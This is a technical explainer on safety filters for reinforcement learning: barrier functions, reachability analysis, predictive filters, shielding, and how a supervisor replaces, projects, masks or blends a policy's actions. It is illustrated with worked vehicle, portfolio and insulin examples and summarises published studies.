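A safety constraint can do almost nothing to improve safety if it ignores future states. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to play air hockey under several kinds of constraint. One hand-written constraint did not ensure that an arm satisfying it now could keep satisfying it. Under this constraint, the arm incurred about as much safety cost as an agent with no constraint.

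Any risk estimate also depends on the state it starts from. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for machines, lists up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a safety filter. If a vehicle is moving at 1 m/s and the supervisor uses a position reading that is 0.1 seconds old, it will estimate risk as if the vehicle were at 0.45 m, where full braking would still have worked, when the vehicle is really at 0.55 m.

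For the vehicle, one line of algebra gives the safe set. Most real systems have no such formula, so engineers approximate the set using whatever model, simulator or record of past failures they have.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The supervisor computes $h$ for the current state, predicts it for the state that the proposed action would produce, and accepts the action if

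$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{now})$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use up.

Suppose a portfolio's volatility, a measure of how widely its value swings, is 15 and its limit is 20. The margin $h$ is 20 minus the volatility, so it is now 5. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the next margin must be at least 3, so the volatility can rise to at most 17. It can then rise to 18.2 in the second step and about 18.9 in the third. If $\alpha$ were 1, the volatility could rise to 20 in a single step.

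If the condition is met at every step, the margin after $k$ steps is at least $(1-\alpha)^k$ times its starting value, which is never negative. A system that starts inside the region therefore stays there, a property control engineers call forward invariance. This guarantee holds only if the prediction of the next state is correct and some available action meets the condition at every step.

Robot controllers usually use a continuous-time version, $dh/dt \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is now a function that is zero at the edge and grows with the margin. If $\alpha(h) = kh$, the slope $k$ sets how fast the system may approach the edge. The test doesn't require simulating the future, and for many machines a standard optimisation routine can find the nearest acceptable action in milliseconds.

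The difficulty is choosing $h$. For the vehicle, the obvious choice is the remaining distance, $1-p$, which limits the speed to $k$ times that distance. The supervisor controls the braking, however, and braking changes speed only gradually. Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Receding Horizon Control using Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, describe the usual remedy, a higher-order barrier function. It applies the same kind of condition a second time, to the gap between the permitted and actual speeds. The permitted speed falls as the vehicle gets closer to the limit, so a vehicle travelling at exactly that speed has to brake at $k$ times its speed to stay within it. At 0.6 m, this gives:

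| Slope $k$ | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Braking then required (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

With a slope of 1, the vehicle must slow to 0.4 m/s, although 0.89 m/s would be safe. With a slope of 4, the condition permits a speed from which the vehicle needs 1.28 m to stop, then requires more than six times the available braking. With a slope of 2, a vehicle at 0.8 m/s can still stop in time, but the supervisor has no available action that meets the condition.

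Sabouni and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in general. A shallow slope makes the controller too cautious, while a steep one has no effect until the system is near the edge and may then require more than the machine can do. They add that the basic method is short-sighted because it makes no predictions, and that a digital controller can miss what happens between its updates. Their controller enforces barrier conditions over a plan of several steps, and a reinforcement learning agent adjusts the slopes as conditions change. In simulations of automated vehicles merging into traffic, it was left with no acceptable action far less often than controllers with hand-tuned slopes.

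A better barrier function for the vehicle also subtracts the stopping distance, giving $h = 1 - p - v^2/2$. This is positive only where full braking can still stop the vehicle in time, so full braking always meets the condition. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, the main difficulty of the approach is finding such a function for a complicated machine with limited motors or brakes.

### Reachability values

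Reachability analysis computes the safe set from a model of the system, so nobody has to guess a formula. It starts with a harm function $g(s)$, which is positive in states that break a limit and negative in states that do not. For the vehicle, $g = p - 1$, the distance past the limit. The aim is to find $Q(s,a)$, the worst harm that will ever occur if the system takes action $a$ now and the best possible actions afterward. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a paper on robot safety that also uses a braking example of this kind, give the equation that it satisfies:

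$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{\, g(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The worst harm from now on is the larger of the present harm and the worst harm from the next state onward, assuming the best action is taken there. Equations that define a value now in terms of the value one step later are called Bellman equations. The ordinary critic described earlier adds rewards, so a later gain can make up for a present loss. This equation takes the maximum instead, so nothing can make up for a violation.

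An action is acceptable if its value is zero or less. Suppose the vehicle's supervisor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the policy proposes to keep moving at 1 m/s. At 0.35 m, the vehicle would reach 0.45 m and could then stop at 0.95 m, so the proposal's value is −0.05 and it is acceptable. At 0.45 m, the same proposal would leave the vehicle unable to stop before 1.05 m, so its value is +0.05 and the supervisor rejects it. The values also let the supervisor choose the less harmful action when a violation is unavoidable. At 0.6 m, for example, braking immediately has a value of 0.1, while waiting one step has a value of 0.2.

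A computer can solve the equation exactly by dividing the possible states into a grid, starting with the harm at each point, and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. If the model is correct and the grid is fine enough, this gives the largest possible safe set, so a supervisor based on it intervenes only when necessary.

The amount of computation grows with every number needed to describe the state. With 100 grid values for each number, the vehicle's position and speed require 10,000 points. Four numbers require 100 million points, six require a trillion, and the eight-number car model that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* uses for highway driving would require ten thousand trillion. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* computes the exact set for an example with four numbers, but it describes the method as requiring too much computation for high-dimensional nonlinear systems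 in real time. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on assistance for racing drivers, warns that safety filters in general can be hard to compute for systems with many dimensions and complex dynamics.

A neural network can replace the grid. It learns the values from sampled steps, which can come from a simulator, and estimates them for states it has never encountered. Oh and colleagues list applications that grid methods can't handle, including walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed racing. But the network lacks the grid's guarantee. Its estimates can be wrong in states that were rare in training, where an estimate that is too low looks the same as a correct one.

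Discounting adds an error of its own. Training is more stable if the network learns a discounted version of the equation:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{\, g(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big\}$$

Suppose a vehicle on ice will slide from 0.6 m to 1.1 m in five equal steps and stop there, whatever its controller does. The true value is 0.1 from the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value is about 0.085, so a supervisor using the usual threshold of zero would still treat the state as dangerous. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is about −0.03, and the supervisor would treat the state as safe. A discount factor closer to 1 or a safety margin reduces this error, but neither removes errors in the network itself. Zhang, Singh and colleagues therefore describe their learned critic as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

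### Predictive filters

A predictive filter works out whether the system can still reach safety from its current state, without first computing the whole safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed a version for reinforcement learning. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the current state and the proposed action.
2. It uses a model to search for a plan, a fixed number of steps long, whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Every state and action in the plan has to stay within its limits.
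3. The plan has to end in a region that engineers already know how to keep safe. For the vehicle, this could be a standstill anywhere short of the limit.
4. If a plan exists, the system executes its first action, which is the proposed action itself if that can begin a valid plan.
5. If no plan exists, the filter searches again for a plan that is one step shorter. The unused part of the last successful plan is always a solution. Once that runs out, the system is in the known safe region and a simple controller takes over.

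Because of the last step, the filter does not need the safe set in advance. At 0.35 m and 1 m/s, the vehicle's filter accepts one more step at full speed because a plan exists that stops the vehicle at 0.95 m. At 0.45 m, the filter cannot find a plan that starts with another full-speed step, but the vehicle can still brake fully by following the previous plan.

The argument so far assumes a perfect model. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted path with a tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability. The tube widens with each step into the future, so the filter tightens the limits more for later steps in the plan. This guarantees that, with at least the chosen probability, the system never breaks a limit. The guarantee is stronger than a limit on average cost, but it depends on the model's error estimates.

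Other predictive filters skip the search. Model predictive shielding, one of the methods that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares, simulates the proposed policy for one update interval and the fallback policy after that. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a known safe region, the filter allows the proposed action; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

The risk estimate therefore depends on the quality of the fallback policy. If the vehicle's fallback policy braked at only 0.5 m/s², it would need 1 m to stop from 1 m/s. The filter would then reject that speed anywhere past the start of the track, although full braking would stop the vehicle in time from positions up to 0.5 m.

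A filter can also intervene when the policy would have been safe without it. In a highway simulation from *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, the car's lane was clear, but its fallback policy was to cross a lane occupied by another vehicle to reach an empty one. Model predictive shielding repeatedly checked whether the car could safely start this maneuver almost immediately, and overrode the driving policy about a third of the time. Another method, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the car can follow the driving policy before switching to the fallback. It found safe plans that switched later and never intervened.

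In a narrow hallway with a moving obstacle, a robot using gatekeeper waited in a side pocket while the obstacle passed, then reached its goal. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper's search took about eight times as long to compute as model predictive shielding when the program tried switching times one after another, but no longer when it tried them in parallel. Gatekeeper still depends on the fallback policy and on the model.

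A small error in the model can defeat a predictive filter. If the vehicle's brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, the plan that was supposed to stop it at 0.95 m takes it to about 1.08 m. On the way, no plan will satisfy the limits, and the filter will have no basis for choosing an action. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimization problem that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. This problem always has a solution, and the solution steers the system back toward states where the original filter works. The penalty acts as a barrier function, which the computer obtains by planning, so an engineer doesn't have to supply a formula. This method gives the system a way to recover, but it cannot undo a violation that has already happened.

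### Learning the value of a fallback policy

Searching for a plan at every step takes computing time. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, move most of the computation to training. They train a fallback policy solely to keep costs low, and a critic $V$ that estimates the total discounted cost from each state if the fallback policy takes over. Every state where $V$ is below a certain threshold $\bar\xi$ is safe.

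The next state is uncertain because the model is, so the supervisor calculates $V$ for many versions of the next state and combines the results:

$$\mathbb{R}_\beta[V] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta V}\big]$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how much the bad cases count. If the next value is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the average is 4. The formula gives about 4.2 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 5.3 with $\beta = 1$, and approaches 6 as $\beta$ grows. The supervisor accepts an action if the result is at most $\xi$, a number chosen below $\bar\xi$ to leave a margin. The probability of crossing the threshold at the next step is then at most

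$$\delta = e^{-\beta(\bar\xi - \xi)}$$

With a margin of 2, this bound is 13.5 percent for $\beta = 1$ and 1.8 percent for $\beta = 2$. Even at 1.8 percent per step, the bound guarantees only a 69 percent chance of staying below the threshold for 20 steps. Raising $\beta$ further eventually leaves no action that passes the test, a condition that researchers in risk-sensitive control call "neurotic breakdown".

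Lederer and colleagues tested the method on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot earned more reward for running faster, but had a speed limit of 2. Its exact body mass was unknown. A higher $\beta$ reduced both the violations and the reward. At the most permissive settings, the filtered robot exceeded the speed limit about as often as an unfiltered one, but by a smaller amount. The researchers enforced the condition as a penalty so that the robot could recover from a violation, and the formal guarantee does not cover the penalty version.

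### Learned predictors of near-term harm

The methods so far rely on a model, a simulator, or at least a full description of the state. An insulin pump has none of these for its patient. It receives a glucose reading every few minutes, but it cannot observe how much of a meal the patient has absorbed or how much of the last dose has yet to act. A supervisor can instead learn from records which actions led to violations. Each example consists of the recent history, the action taken, and a label for whether a violation followed soon afterward. A network trained on these examples estimates the risk of each action the system could take next.

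In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a short-term risk predictor for insulin dosing and robot navigation. For insulin, its input summarises the last 24 minutes, including the glucose level and trend, the previous dose and the insulin still active. It outputs a risk between 0 and 1 for each candidate dose. The controller excludes doses with a risk above 0.25. If that excludes every dose, it gives the one with the lowest predicted risk.

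The controller also uses risk to rank the remaining doses. Five critics estimate the return from each dose, and the dose's score moves from the highest estimate toward the lowest as its risk rises. If the estimates range from 4 to 10, a dose with a risk of 0.2 scores 8.8.

In a simulator with ten virtual adults, the method kept glucose in the target range 82 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for an ordinary PPO agent. Most of the improvement came from less time above the range. The adults spent 4.2 percent of the time below the range, where the immediate danger is greater, compared with 2.2 percent under PPO. Ten virtual adolescents spent more time in range and less time below it with the method than with PPO. The system also had a hand-written rule that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly too low or falling, so the safety results can't be attributed to the predictor alone.

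The clearest advantage was speed. The predictor's controller took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for a planner that tracked the probabilities of the patient's hidden states, and it kept adults and adolescents in range for longer. In two navigation tasks, the method reduced safety costs by more than 60 percent and reward by slightly more than half compared with PPO.

Liu and colleagues compared the predictor's risk estimates with a figure calculated using the controller's risk formula, but with the actual glucose response at the next step in place of the predicted one. The estimates had a correlation of 0.998 with this figure and fell on the same side of the threshold 98 percent of the time. This confirms that the network predicts the next glucose response well. It doesn't establish whether the formula identifies danger, especially since insulin keeps acting for hours.

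Learned predictors also have a weaker guarantee. If the predicted risk is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, an action that passes a threshold of 0.25 has a true risk of at most $0.25 + \epsilon$. A standard formula that Liu and colleagues use gives an error of about 0.014 for 10,000 independent examples, with 95 percent confidence. That error is small relative to 0.25 but far too large for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million examples. Glucose readings taken minutes apart are not independent, so the number needed would be higher, and the guarantee does not apply if conditions change after training.

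### Long-term harm under uncertainty

A near-term predictor can miss a danger just beyond its horizon. Günster and colleagues therefore train a critic to estimate the discounted sum of all future violations, where zero means none will occur. The estimate assumes the system keeps following its current policy, which a reachability value does not. A state may look dangerous only because the policy has not yet learned to handle it, so the region the supervisor considers safe can expand as training proceeds.

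The critic models the possible harm from a state as a normal distribution, and the supervisor limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average harm in the worst cases. For the worst 10 percent, this is the mean plus about 1.76 standard deviations. A state with a mean harm of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a CVaR of about 0.38, while a state with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a CVaR of about 0.63. A limit of 0.5 allows the first state and excludes the second, even though the second has the lower mean.

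The limit cannot be zero in practice because the network's estimate of harm is always slightly positive. The method therefore adjusts the limit after each run, lowering it if the actual violations exceeded a budget and raising it if they stayed below that budget. It also stores unsafe steps in a separate memory, because recent experience contains fewer failures as the policy improves, and a critic trained only on that experience would underestimate the risk.

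Günster and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to get past another robot whose moving arm it could only partly observe. Their method was safer and more successful in this task than every alternative they tried, and it was the only one that learned to actively avoid collisions. In air hockey, it was safer than the other methods that had to learn from violations, but it learned more slowly and hit the puck less boldly near the edges of the table.

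The method needs a model of how the robot responds to commands, which it uses to turn the risk estimate into a corrected action, but it does not need a formula for long-term safety. The robot also has to enter unsafe states before the critic can learn to recognise them, which Günster and colleagues consider an obstacle to training directly on real machines. They expect that starting from previously recorded data would greatly reduce safety violations early in training.

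## How a supervisor changes a proposed action

When a supervisor rates a proposed action as too risky, it can switch to a prepared action, make the smallest change that meets the limit, or average the proposal with the output of a safer controller. It can also remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Depending on the method, the same proposal can lead to quite different executed actions.

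Suppose a fund holds two assets whose prices move independently, with volatilities of 30 and 10 percent, and its supervisor caps the volatility of the whole portfolio at 20 percent. If a share $w$ of the money is in the first asset, the portfolio's volatility is

$$\sigma(w) = \sqrt{0.3^2\,w^2 + 0.1^2\,(1-w)^2}$$

The policy proposes a 90/10 split, which has a volatility of 27 percent. The cap allows at most 65.7 percent in the first asset.

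### Replacement

Under replacement, the supervisor passes a permitted action unchanged and substitutes another for a forbidden one:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } a_{\text{proposed}} \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in state $s$, and $\psi$ is the rule that supplies the substitute. The Simplex architecture works this way. If the fund's substitute is an even split, the portfolio's volatility falls to 15.8 percent, well below the cap. The rule is also abrupt. A 65/35 proposal passes with a volatility of 19.8 percent, while a 66/34 proposal, at 20.1 percent, becomes 50/50.

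The supervisor can take the substitute action from a fallback policy or draw it at random from the permitted actions. To draw at random, the supervisor must work out a range of permitted actions, whereas a fallback policy has to supply only one. Krasowski and colleagues therefore consider a fallback the only feasible choice in complex situations where time is short. Replacement works for both discrete actions, such as "brake" or "change lane", and continuous ones, such as a steering angle.

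### Projection

Projection executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \| a - a_{\text{proposed}} \|$$

For the fund, this is a split of about 65.7/34.3, which has a volatility of exactly 20 percent. Projection suits continuous actions because it needs a measure of distance. With discrete actions, there may be no sensible way to say whether "brake" is closer to "change lane" or to "turn". The distance also doesn't account for reward, so the nearest permitted action may not be the most profitable.

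Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined projection with a barrier function $h$. At each step, their supervisor looks for the smallest correction $c$ to add to the proposed action:

$$\min_{c,\ \epsilon \ge 0}\ \|c\| + K\epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat h(\text{next}) - k\sigma \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{now}) - \epsilon$$

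The term $\hat h(\text{next})$ is the predicted margin after the corrected action, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that prediction. The corrected action must also stay within the limits of the machine's motors. The slack $\epsilon$ lets the supervisor violate the condition, but the penalty $K$ is so large, for example $10^{12}$, that it does so only when no available action can satisfy the condition.

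The supervisor starts from a rough model of the machine and learns the rest from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates both an unknown function and the uncertainty of that estimate. In the earlier barrier example, the portfolio's volatility could rise from 15 to 17 in one step. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, the supervisor accepts a predicted volatility of at most 16. As data accumulates and $\sigma$ shrinks, this limit rises toward 17.

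Cheng and colleagues restrict $h$ to linear functions and assume that the action affects the next state linearly. This makes the problem a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve at every step. In their tests, the design kept an inverted pendulum and simulated cars following one another safe throughout training.

### Masking

With masking, the supervisor acts before the policy chooses. For discrete actions, it sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1:

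$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Suppose the fund can choose only splits in steps of 10 percentage points. The mask removes 70/30 and everything riskier. If the policy gave 80 percent of its probability to the removed splits, 15 percent to 60/40 and 5 percent to 50/50, it now picks 60/40 with 75 percent probability and 50/50 with 25 percent. The 60/40 split, now the riskiest available, has a volatility of 18.4 percent.

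The supervisor has to check every action on the list, so the work grows with the length of the list. Continuous actions can't be checked one by one. Krasowski and colleagues, who found no earlier method for masking them, propose squeezing the whole range of actions into the permitted range:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = a_{\min}^{\text{safe}} + \left(a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\min}\right) \frac{a_{\max}^{\text{safe}} - a_{\min}^{\text{safe}}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

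Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. For the fund, the full range is 0 to 100 percent in the first asset, so the largest usable safe range is 34.3 to 65.7 percent. The 90/10 proposal becomes about 62.5/37.5, with a volatility of 19.1 percent. A 40/60 proposal, which was already permitted, becomes about 47/53, which is riskier. The least volatile split, 10/90, is no longer available. Masking is easy to apply to discrete actions, but for continuous ones it works well only where the permitted set is close to a box in the middle of the range.

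### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduces a supervisor for discrete actions that can work by masking or by replacement. The supervisor's designers provide a set of safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They also provide an abstraction, a simplified model that includes everything the environment might do.

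An algorithm treats the abstraction and the rules as a game. The environment picks any event the abstraction allows, the system picks an action, and the system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The safe set contains every state from which the system can avoid losing, no matter which events the environment picks. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in this set.

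One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If it opened at 94 litres, the level could rise by 6 litres before the valve was allowed to close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The policy learns how to save energy on heating, which the shield has no information about.

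Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always permits at least one action. They also prove that it interferes minimally, meaning that it forbids an action only if that action would have a real chance of leading to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. Both proofs depend on the abstraction being accurate. If the real tank filled at 3 litres per second, the shield could let it overflow.

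When the shield works by replacing unsafe actions, the policy can submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one, or chooses a safe action itself if none on the list is safe. In one test, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path.

In a simulated driving task, an unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface without changing the score. The policy worked from screen images, but the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers collected. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the computation needed to construct a shield grows exponentially with the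 number of discrete states, so the method applies only where that number is small.

### Blending

Blending averages the proposed action with one from a safer controller:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \beta\, a_{\text{safe}} + (1-\beta)\, a_{\text{proposed}}$$

The weight $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. This rule suits continuous actions, since the average of two discrete actions, such as "buy" and "sell", is usually not an available action.

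A blend can break a limit that the safe action meets. A split of about 78/22 is halfway between the fund's proposal and its projection, and its volatility is about 23.5 percent. Because the projection lies exactly on the cap, giving it any weight below 1 breaks the cap. If the safe action is the 50/50 split instead, it still needs a weight of at least 61 percent. Blending two permitted actions can also be dangerous. If the safe controller would steer left around a tree and the policy would steer right, averaging the two can cause a crash into the tree.

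*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) presents RL-AR, a method in which the weight depends on the state. The safe controller uses an estimated model to plan several steps ahead within the limits. A neural network called the focus module sets the weight, $\beta$, which starts close to 1 in every state, so the safe controller largely determines the action at first. Training then moves $\beta$ toward the value that gives the blended action the highest return, as estimated by the critic. Frequently visited states have more influence on this training, so $\beta$ stays high in unfamiliar states. If the policy becomes optimal, the best value of $\beta$ is zero.

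They tested RL-AR on two simulations of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor, and a cart that balances a pole. This table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training runs:

| Method | Glucose | Glucose, complex model | Reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller plus unweighted learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
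| Constrained Policy Optimization | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| Soft actor-critic, no safety measures | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

After training, RL-AR performed clearly better than the safe controller alone. It also outperformed the soft actor-critic agent in three of the four tasks and did about as well in the fourth. In further glucose tests, Tian and colleagues changed two properties of the simulated patient without updating the safe controller's model. Failures appeared only when both properties were at or below three-eighths of the model's values. The researchers attribute all of these failures to the safe controller's reliance on its inaccurate model.

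These results are good, but RL-AR does not check the blended action against the limit. The theory bounds only how far its cumulative reward can differ from the safe controller's. The focus module also withdraws protection where the critic's uncertainty is low, and uncertainty can be low in a familiar state because a rare accident has not happened there yet. RiPO, the trading system of Li and colleagues, also uses blending.

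### A benchmark of three rules

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking in simulations of balancing an inverted pendulum and keeping a quadrotor hovering despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times from different random starting points. All three rules used the same safe set, so differences in the results came from how the supervisor changed the action.

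None of the supervised systems broke a limit. On the pendulum, the three rules scored about equally, and the trained policies rarely needed correction. The rules' scores differed more on the quadrotor task. The table shows the results after training for policies that learned as if their own proposals had been executed, which is one of several ways to train under correction. Rewards closer to zero are better, and replacement here means a random draw from the permitted actions.

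| Algorithm | Replacement: reward | Replacement: steps changed | Projection: reward | Projection: steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| TD3 (continuous) | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| Soft actor-critic (continuous) | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |
| DQN (discrete) | −0.05 | 0% | −0.09 | 12% |
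| Average | −0.18 | 8% | −0.24 | 37% |

Replacement scored higher than projection with four of the five algorithms and intervened less with all of them. Masking's scores varied more, from −0.16 with TD3, better than both replacement and projection, to −0.43 with continuous PPO, worse than both. Without a supervisor, the three algorithms with continuous actions scored around −0.9 and had violation rates of about 95 percent. Unsupervised PPO with discrete actions scored −0.11, slightly better than the supervised versions, and had no violations after training.

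Krasowski and colleagues found two practical problems with projection. Projection usually puts the system at the edge of what is permitted, which leaves fewer permitted actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none. Small numerical errors can also make the optimisation problem unsolvable. They suggest projecting to a point inside the edge, by a small margin that the system learns.

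The ranking depends on the kind of replacement. When replacement used a fallback policy instead of a random draw, it averaged about −0.23, hardly more than projection, and changed 20 percent of steps. The random draw's advantage may not hold in other tasks. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which the fallback did better.

Both benchmark tasks also reward the machine for staying near the middle of its safe region, so a rule that moves it away from the edge reduces the reward only slightly. The fund's policy, by contrast, favors holding as much of the volatile asset as possible, and it ends up with 65.7 percent under projection and 50 percent under the fallback.

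The benchmark does not cover blending, and Tian and colleagues did not test RL-AR against any of the benchmark's three rules. Other recent work addresses system size and the need for a correct model. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for provable safety in larger systems. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers shields that guarantee a probability of staying safe, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers shields that use a learned model.

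### When no action is permitted

Replacement, projection and masking work only if at least one action is permitted. A correct model and a safe starting state can ensure this, as they do for a shield, but the model may no longer be correct after the market or machine changes. Suppose a crisis raises the volatilities of the fund's two assets to 60 and 25 percent. Even the least volatile split, about 15/85, then has a volatility of 23.1 percent, so no split meets the 20 percent cap.

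**Relaxing the limit.** The supervisor can accept a violation and make it as small as possible. The slack $\epsilon$ in Cheng and colleagues' formula does this automatically. If the slack never exceeds some maximum $\epsilon_{\max}$, the system stays inside a larger region with the same probability as before:

$$h \ge -\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and a slack of at most 0.4 points per step, the volatility can drift up to 21, one point over the limit. The slack has to stay within that maximum everywhere up to 21, not just up to the original limit. If the system reaches a worse state than the supervisor's designers considered, the bound of 21 is not guaranteed.

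The probability also falls as a run gets longer. With $k = 2$, it is about 95 percent for a single step but 36 percent for 20 steps with independent errors. A long run therefore needs a larger $k$ and a more cautious supervisor.

**Calling the fallback policy.** How much of the original guarantee this preserves depends on why the supervisor found no permitted action. Sometimes one exists but the computer failed to find it, as with the numerical errors in projection. If the supervisor checked a fallback plan at an earlier step, it can follow that plan, and the guarantee still holds in full.

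If the system has actually left the safe set, the fallback policy can no longer guarantee safety. Its action may not even be the best one available, because its designers chose the policy for other conditions. The fund's even split had a volatility of 15.8 percent in normal times but 32.5 percent in the crisis, much higher than that of the 15/85 split. Moving everything into cash would meet the cap, but only if the fund can still sell its holdings.

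**Choosing the least harmful action.** The supervisor can choose the available action with the lowest predicted harm, as the robot safety filter FAITH does. For the fund, this is the 15/85 split. Relaxing the cap with a very large penalty on slack leads to the same split, because the size of the violation then outweighs closeness to the proposal. If the predictions are right, no other available action would have been less harmful, but the chosen action can still do any amount of harm.

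The choice also depends on how far ahead the supervisor measures harm. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, look at the entire future. Their system has a regular controller that minimises cost and an emergency controller that maximises

$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} \log P(\text{no violation in the first } n \text{ steps})$$

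$\lambda$ measures how slowly the chance of survival shrinks. The emergency controller maximises $\lambda$ against the worst actions the regular controller could take, so its protection does not depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions.

The method assumes that some emergency policy meets the safety requirement and that every action in a safe state has some chance of leading to another safe state. It therefore does not cover states where a violation is certain at the next step. Even where the method applies, if the survival probability is below 1 at every step, a violation will eventually happen, and the best emergency policy can only delay it.

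## Training a policy whose actions are corrected

When a supervisor changes an action, the policy receives the reward for an action it did not propose. Designers can deal with this in three ways. They can train the policy on its own and add the supervisor afterward. They can run the supervisor during training and treat it as part of the environment, so that a correction affects the learner as friction or wind would. Or they can build the supervisor into the policy as its last step, so that the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. The choice affects how much reward the supervised system earns and how much the policy comes to depend on its supervisor.

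### Adding the supervisor after training

This is the simplest arrangement. It works with any existing policy, and the supervisor's calculations do not slow down training. The drawback is that the policy has learned which actions are best when all are available.

Suppose a robot has two wheel motors and drives straight when both have the same setting. The policy proposes a setting of 2 for each, but the left motor is overheating and the supervisor limits it to 1. Projection replaces the proposal with the closest permitted action, 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the robot veers left. Setting both motors to 1 would have kept it driving straight.

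*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that projection can lose reward in this way even if the critic is exactly right about every permitted action. For Q-learning, in which the policy picks the action that the critic rates highest, the paper recommends skipping the projection and picking the highest-rated permitted action, which for the robot is 1 and 1. The critic's training must also consider only permitted actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise the estimates include rewards from actions that the supervisor will never allow.

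A policy trained without the supervisor may also keep proposing actions that the supervisor rejects. Suppose a drone's policy steers it toward a limit. The supervisor turns the drone back, which makes the policy's command safe again, so the supervisor lets the command through and the drone returns to the limit. Engineers call this repeated switching chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) measured it on a small four-rotor drone. Under a standard predictive filter, the drone swung back and forth near the limit by an average of 16.3 cm.

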